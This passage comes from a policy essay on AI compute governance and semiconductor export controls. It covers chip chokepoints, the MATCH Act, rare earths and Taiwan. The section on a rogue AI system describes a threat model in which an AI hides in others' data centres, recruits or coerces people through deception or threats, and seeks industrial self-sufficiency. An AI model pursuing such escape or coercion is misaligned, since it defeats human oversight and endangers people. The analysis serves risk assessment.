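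*Plan A* tries to secure the second condition by slowing research on algorithms and letting computing power grow instead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that unless governments also stop researchers from sharing discoveries, somebody will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, making limits on data centres useless. Another replied that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely. That figure is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but the evidence for it comes from very small models, so it is weak support for a treaty.

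A third reader preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, hoping to gain 15 to 30 years. This looks like the weaker choice against a hidden project, because new methods spread, unlike chips. If the monitored developers' chip stock also stopped growing, the gap would widen by only about a quarter in three years instead of tenfold. But *Plan A* leaves the world with far more chips, and if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly use them for the work it had banned.

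Both proposals treat new chips as an easier problem than existing ones. Centrifuge plants can stay hidden for decades, but a factory for advanced chips is harder to hide because it depends on a handful of toolmakers. Scher and colleagues want to monitor chip production from the fabrication of memory and logic dies onward, and to halt it wherever monitoring is impossible. Their definition of advanced chips begins at 28 nm, so it would cover the factories that Russia hopes to open. They think that if countries dismantled the chip industry altogether, a state that broke the agreement might take a decade or more to build what it needed. That is in line with the forecasts for Chinese lithography, but a state that had to start without working machines would probably take longer.

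### A rogue AI system that uses existing industry

An AI system outside its developers' control would need little hardware to keep running. DeepSeek V4-Pro's parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at roughly four bits each. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, such a group of chips could therefore run a frontier model but not train one. They accept this, and argue that governments must act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run.

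A rogue AI system hidden in someone else's data centre is not really cut off, because it benefits from the same power stations, repair crews and chip factories as the data centre's other users. The people who work there don't need to know that it exists. It is vulnerable because it doesn't control any of these, and the computers' owner can turn them off.

It could reduce that risk by getting people to work for it through payment, deception or threats. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks AI systems might take over the world while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. If they needed a few hundred or a few thousand people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough.

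At present the number is far higher. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems would take tens of millions of people. Lee imagines humans wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do, which he thinks could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace them. He still expects this to take tens of millions of people because the work is so scattered. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that machines cannot.

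Nobody has properly counted these people, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number shrinks. For now, two people who disagree about nearly everything else share an informed guess of "tens of millions".

### Rebuilding industry without people

Under Cotra's deliberately extreme test, an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

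A rogue AI system would first have to keep its power on. If chips kept failing at 7% a year, half would still work after nine and a half years. The electricity grid, cooling systems and buildings would need repairs much sooner, and that takes robots that can reach a fault and fix it. The 7% rate is also for a data centre that somebody maintains.

At first, the AI could easily make more copies of itself by rewriting its software to fit more of them on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would need new hardware. Cotra lists the steps: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, printing chips with lithography machines, and building data centres and power plants. Each step needs its own equipment, spare parts and transport. The blogger dnhkng calls this dependence a "silicon leash", noting that an advanced chip factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to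 five years to build. A superintelligent system might design better chips, but it would still need someone to make them.

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

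Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks poor control holds back today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do, and that AI is improving control quickly. Lee doubts that any robot hand comes close to a human one, and sees cost and durability as even bigger obstacles. Delivery robots that worked well when he saw them six years earlier are still not everywhere.

The number of robots working at any time depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million. Even if each lasts only two years, at least 7 million will be working then, and robots will supply the equivalent of tens of millions of workers a year or two later than Cotra's ten years, assuming that a robot can do one person's work. If each lasts only a week, fewer than 100,000 will be working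 at any time, so they could not supply the equivalent of tens of millions of workers.

Growth could be faster than that if robots built the factories that made more robots. Some researchers expect this kind of growth, which they call an industrial explosion. AI would first direct human workers more productively, then robots would take over the work, and industry would double in size in less and less time. Self-copying machinery can double very fast, as bacteria do, but robot factories would also need chips and the lithography machines that make them.

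Lee's other objection concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. China's EUV project makes this plausible, since it has struggled even with former ASML engineers on its staff. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge before any disaster, because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, as people do. Lee is not sure about the profits, because chip factories have probably already automated most of their routine work. His interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the incentive to automate is even weaker for the thousands of obscure parts further up the supply chain.

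Cotra's first answer is the stronger one, but it describes an industry that people have automated for their own reasons. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, factories, their equipment and power. She thinks AI is already close to being able to make at least some research progress without people. In production, however, the output of any major sector would fall to zero if people stopped working in it today.

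A rogue system's prospects therefore depend heavily on when it breaks away. If people have already automated the mines, factories and power stations, it needs only to take control of them. Otherwise, it would have to build a workforce and reproduce the same supply chain of machines, optics and materials that China expects to spend a decade or more replacing.

Cotra also mentions a route that avoids most of this chain. A superintelligent system might persuade people to run laboratory experiments that lead to tiny, partly biological machines that are built from common elements and can copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find such a solution eventually, but suspects that it would take decades. Nobody has built anything of the kind, so historical chip programmes and robot production figures provide little evidence about who is right.

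## What export controls on chokepoints can and cannot achieve

An export control hurts its target when few companies sell the goods and the target would need years to make its own. Lithography machines meet both conditions better than almost anything else traded, and the United States has built its policy towards Chinese AI around them and the chips they print. The policy also hurts the United States and its allies, and it loses some of its power once they use it.

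### Where the leverage comes from

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this kind of power to the shape of business networks. Trade, finance and communications tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections and because the busiest firms learn fastest. Companies build these hubs to make money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

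Legal authority to cut off a country matters as much as having the hub. With European agreement, the United States could watch and cut off users of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet it could only watch, because it had no laws to make American companies exclude another country. Oil offers much less leverage because there are many sellers.

The most important hub in chipmaking is ASML, a Dutch company. The United States can restrict its exports through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from a subsidiary in San Diego.

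A small number of suppliers is not enough on its own, as the raids on Germany's ball-bearing factories showed. The damage depends on time:

length of shortage = time to replace − time that stocks last

Huawei's stockpile of HBM lasted about two years after the American ban, and Chinese makers may supply large volumes by 2028, so the ban may cause a serious shortage for only a year or two. China never had any EUV machines to stockpile, so the shortage of those lasts until it can make its own.

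The formula also explains why servicing matters so much. The 350 or so advanced ASML machines already in China could last for many years, but only if someone maintains them. A ban on parts and servicing shortens the life of these machines, which a ban on new sales doesn't affect.

### Ranking the chokepoints

The table ranks the main chokepoints against China, mostly by how long China would need to replace each one and partly by how easily governments can enforce a ban.

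| Chokepoint | When China could replace it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Late 2030s or early 2040s | Easy, with one seller and very large machines |
| Servicing and parts for installed DUV machines | Early to mid-2030s, when domestic machines could take over | Fairly easy for ASML's own staff, harder for second-hand parts |
| New immersion DUV machines | Early to mid-2030s for 7 nm chips | Fairly easy if the Netherlands and Japan agree |
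| Finished AI chips | After 2030 in comparable volume | Hard, with small goods and many resellers |
| Cloud access | After 2030, as for chips | Quick to cut off, but customers can hide who they are |
| HBM | About 2028 for large volumes | Moderate, with three makers but small goods |
| Design software | Already possible for older processes, years away for the newest | Hard, because users can copy it |

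Restricting the servicing of DUV machines ranks above banning sales of new ones because it affects every machine China has already bought, while a ban affects only the few dozen it would buy each year. This ranking is somewhat uncertain because Chinese engineers already repair some machines without ASML and might learn to repair the rest sooner than they could build new ones.

HBM ranks low, even though it limits Huawei's output most in 2026, because the shortage could be short. Design software ranks last because Huawei said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for 14 nm and older chips. Designers of leading-edge chips still need American suppliers to update their tools for each new manufacturing process.

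Better tracking could make the control on finished chips easier to enforce. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor inventories, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia has also said that cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that lets the American government audit where their processors are. Both measures apply the panopticon effect to hardware. But industry groups argued, in a letter quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), that such tracking would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted".

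### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The first controls targeted individual companies. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The same year, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC. In 2020 the United States extended the Huawei controls to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. TSMC stopped openly supplying Huawei that September, and SMIC joined the Entity List in December.

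In October 2022 the United States expanded its export controls to target China's whole AI industry. The new rule restricted advanced chips, the machines for making them and the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own limits on chipmaking machines in 2023. The United States tightened its chip limits in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2024.

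American policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In May it withdrew a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. It allowed H20 sales again in July, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

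In the summer of 2025 Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In September they told large technology firms to stop ordering another processor that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The United States granted licences for the H200 in May 2026, but Roll Call reports that its sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia sold more in the third quarter before it stopped shipping. In November the United States restricted the renting of processors abroad.

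These reversals probably encouraged substitution as much as a steady ban would have. A Chinese company that can buy American chips this year but may lose access next year has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, senators from both parties introduced a companion bill on 8 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on 22 April, according to The Next Web.

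The original bill had two parts. One would ban sales and servicing of "chokepoint" equipment, such as immersion DUV machines, anywhere in China. The other would apply Entity List-style restrictions to exports, servicing and technical support for a much wider range of equipment at all factories run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office. The original bill would also have banned sales to China of cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes in very cold silicon, but an amendment removed this blanket ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

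Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) explains that if they did not, the United States would control foreign-made equipment that uses American software, technology or components.

The Dutch government calls the controls proposed in the MATCH Act an overreach, and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, says allies should agree on export controls through consultation. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026), while IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

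The bill's supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The package also includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that negotiators had shortened that ban from two years to 18 months by July. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the three bills needed, agreed to include them.

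By then negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. This matters because ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argued that the bill's great strength was that no later administration could undo its controls alone. With a permission requirement, an administration could still allow servicing as part of a trade deal.

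The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until the next year. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it.

### What the controls have cost China

Supporters say the controls have set China back years in computing power. A rough calculation supports them, at least for chips. Before the controls, China provided a fifth or more of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies still received a fifth of Nvidia's output, they would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, around five times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a fivefold difference is a lag of 1.8 years. The lag in models would be shorter, at five to nine months, because better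 algorithms also raise capability.

This calculation overstates what the controls achieved. Chinese developers made up part of the loss by smuggling and renting processors, and Beijing's own limits on purchases caused some of the remaining loss. But the calculation also leaves out a benefit to the leader. TSMC can make only so many chips, so each one that Nvidia does not sell to China is available to an American buyer.

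### Whether the controls created a stronger rival

Critics think the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had always lacked. American Affairs argues that Chinese chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines if the United States had not forced them to, and concludes that the chokepoint strategy has failed. It quotes an industry insider who called the shift from foreign to domestic tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales have grown recently, which supports the claim that the controls brought them customers.

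The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the export controls of 2022. It founded its national chip fund in 2014 and set self-sufficiency targets in 2015. But the controls made chipmakers risk their wafers on untested machines, which the fund could not do. State funding has also increased. American Affairs describes a new state venture fund, launched in late 2025, that is meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) and invest it over fifteen to twenty years. It also reports slow spending, corruption scandals and rivalry between ministries, so not all of this money will produce working machines.

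Chinese firms have made the least progress in lithography, the main chokepoint, so the conclusion that the strategy has failed is too strong. American Affairs itself calls the day when Chinese firms are free of American technology "still quite distant".

The order of the controls also helped China. The United States restricted AI chips in 2022, but Chinese firms kept importing immersion lithography machines in large numbers until 2024. The chip restrictions gave Huawei a protected market, and SMIC could still buy the machines to make chips for that market. If the United States had restricted the machines first, Huawei would have had less protection from foreign competition and SMIC would have had fewer machines.

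ASML says a ban now would only speed up China's own toolmaking, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, and a Chinese firm began series production of immersion machines even while ASML could still sell an older model there. But ASML is probably right that a ban would give Chinese machines much more of the factory use they need to improve.

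Selling China more AI chips would not reliably keep it dependent either, because Beijing can limit purchases, as it did with the H20 and H200. The United States therefore never fully controlled whether Huawei had a protected market.

### What economists have found about embargoes and innovation

The best evidence that isolation can create an industry comes from Napoleon's blockade of Britain, which protected some parts of France from British competition much more than others. Smugglers evaded the blockade by taking longer routes, so trade between Britain and northern France became far more expensive, while routes to southern France changed little. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing how many mechanical cotton spindles each region had before and after the blockade.

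France started well behind Britain, with about 900 spinning jennies in 1790 against Britain's 18,000, and its machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much. The regions that the blockade protected most then expanded fastest. In an earlier version of the study, Juhász (2015) estimates that moving from a region at the 25th percentile of protection to one at the 75th added about as many spindles as the average region had at the end of the blockade. Firms in the more protected regions were more productive thirty years later, and each extra spindle in 1812 was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

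Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French firms obtained blueprints and hired some English and Irish engineers, but they had to build up most of the tacit knowledge themselves. They succeeded, so the ban on machines did not stop a protected industry from growing.

The French cotton industry is limited evidence about chips for several reasons. A spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and an ordinary workshop could build one. French mill owners did not have to wait for another industry to master a task like polishing the mirrors in lithography machines. Juhász also compares regions of France with each other, which shows where the industry grew but not how much France as a whole caught up with Britain. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, though its growing exports suggest that some firms became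 competitive without that protection.

According to the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász cautions against using the result to defend protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world. That caution applies less to Chinese toolmakers, since the controls exist to stop such transfers. Juhász also says the argument for protecting young industries works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and China is well behind it in lithography.

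Two other studies find that inventors respond when an input becomes scarce. Walker Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, examined British patents during the American Civil War, when a blockade cut off most of Britain's usual cotton supply. Inventors turned to machines for cleaning and preparing Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to spin. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025), in *Directed Technological Change in Rare Earths*, studied China's restrictions on rare-earth exports around 2010. Outside China, innovation and exports then grew in the industries that used rare earths most. In both cases, inventors learned to use a poorer input or to use less of a scarce one. Chinese developers are doing something similar when they train models on fewer chips, but learning to use fewer chips does not give them an EUV machine.

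Export controls also cost American firms money. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) compares American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese companies with similar firms. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% on average after the announcements, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, which gave Chinese competitors more business than the American government had intended. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with American or allied ones. It measures the effects on suppliers, so it cannot show whether the delay to China justified their losses.

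### Rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own. On 4 April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. Within weeks, some carmakers in the United States and Europe stopped production lines because they had run out of magnets.

The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1% of its national income. By Olson's formula, it could afford even a substitute at a hundred times the price. But no substitute was available at any price that month, and manufacturers held only small stocks.

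In late May the United States restricted China's access to chip design software and to the engines for its new airliner. It lifted both restrictions about six weeks later, in early July, as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences.

In October China announced much broader controls that would have covered goods made outside China if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. These rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Under a truce a few weeks later, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its controls to the subsidiaries of companies on its restricted lists.

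China's leverage will also weaken as China uses it. In July 2025 the American defence department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed the company a minimum price of about twice the market level. But new mines and refineries take years to open, so until at least the early 2030s China can probably answer a severe American control with a severe one of its own. A full embargo on chipmaking parts would therefore put American and European factories at risk as well as Chinese ones.

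### The United States without Taiwan

The greatest weakness on the American side is its dependence on Taiwan for chips. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm was in Taiwan. They calculated that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped production for good, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace them.

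TSMC has since promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Its factory there began making dies for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in 2025, but the dies had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a war or blockade there would have stopped production even of processors whose dies were made in Arizona.

The United States would be in a better position than China under a full embargo. It could buy lithography machines from ASML and memory from South Korea and Micron, so it would have to build factories but not reinvent the equipment inside them. It would also keep its much larger stock of AI chips. But it would lose a large part of its lead over three years with few new chips if Huawei kept expanding.

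Export controls may slightly increase the risk of a war over Taiwan. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Joseph Nye's argument that states are less likely to attack each other's systems if doing so would also damage their own interests. Chinese companies that have lost access to TSMC would be harmed less if it stopped production. The effect on Beijing's decisions is probably small, because a war would harm China far more than the loss of its chip supply. China also still benefits from TSMC, which makes 3 nm phone chips for Xiaomi.

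### The cost of full self-sufficiency

The same 2021 report estimated that if every major region built a complete supply chain for the chips it used, the initial investment would be at least $1 trillion and chip prices would rise by 35% to 65%.

Both figures are smaller than they seem. The world spent about $630 billion on chips in 2024, or 0.6% of world income. At that level of spending, Olson's formula gives a yearly loss of 0.2% to 0.4% of world income. In a later report, from 2024, the two organisations expected companies to invest about $2.3 trillion in chip factories between 2024 and 2032, mostly in a supply chain that would still cross borders. They expected the American share of capacity for making the most advanced logic chips to rise from zero to 28%.

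These estimates are of little use for judging a country that starts without the technology, because they cover the price of factories and equipment and assume that somebody knows how to build them. China could afford its share of $1 trillion, but more money would do little to shorten the time its engineers need to match Zeiss's mirrors. The $1 trillion estimate also covered the chips people used around 2019, before AI companies began buying processors by the million.

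### How using leverage wears it out

A government that uses a chokepoint gives its target a reason to remove it. Farrell and Newman write that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each use of a chokepoint adds to the drawbacks. Their example is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which stopped most of its operations within weeks. The United States got little lasting benefit from revealing its leverage. By the time President Trump reversed the ban that summer in exchange for a $1 billion fine, the Chinese government had already begun to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

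Unused leverage shrinks over time because China is working on substitutes anyway. Suppose Chinese immersion machines can take over 7 nm production in 2033. A ban on servicing ASML's machines could then do harm for up to six years if it began in 2027, but for only two if it began in 2031. An early ban might also bring the 2033 date forward, which would make the difference smaller than four years.

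When a supplier keeps improving its product, export controls gain new leverage. If China builds a good immersion lithography machine, the control on those machines will stop being effective, but China would still lack EUV machines, and later High-NA EUV machines. Improvements to centrifuges created no new leverage, because a basic centrifuge was enough to make material for a bomb.

For the same reason, controls achieve more against an actor that is trying to keep up than against one with a fixed goal. Suppose a leader and a follower each increase their compute 2.5-fold and improve their software threefold every year. A control then cuts the follower's compute growth to 1.5-fold a year.

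| Follower's aim | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 100 times its present effective compute | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Keep up with the leader | Lag stays constant | Lag grows by about three months a year |

The control delays the fixed goal once, by about nine months. For a follower that wants to keep up, it adds 1.3 years of lag after five years and 2.5 after ten. If software improved tenfold a year instead, the control would delay the fixed goal by only about three months, and the follower's lag would grow by two months a year.

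If a government fears a particular capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, export controls can give it only some months to prepare vaccines, monitoring and other defences.
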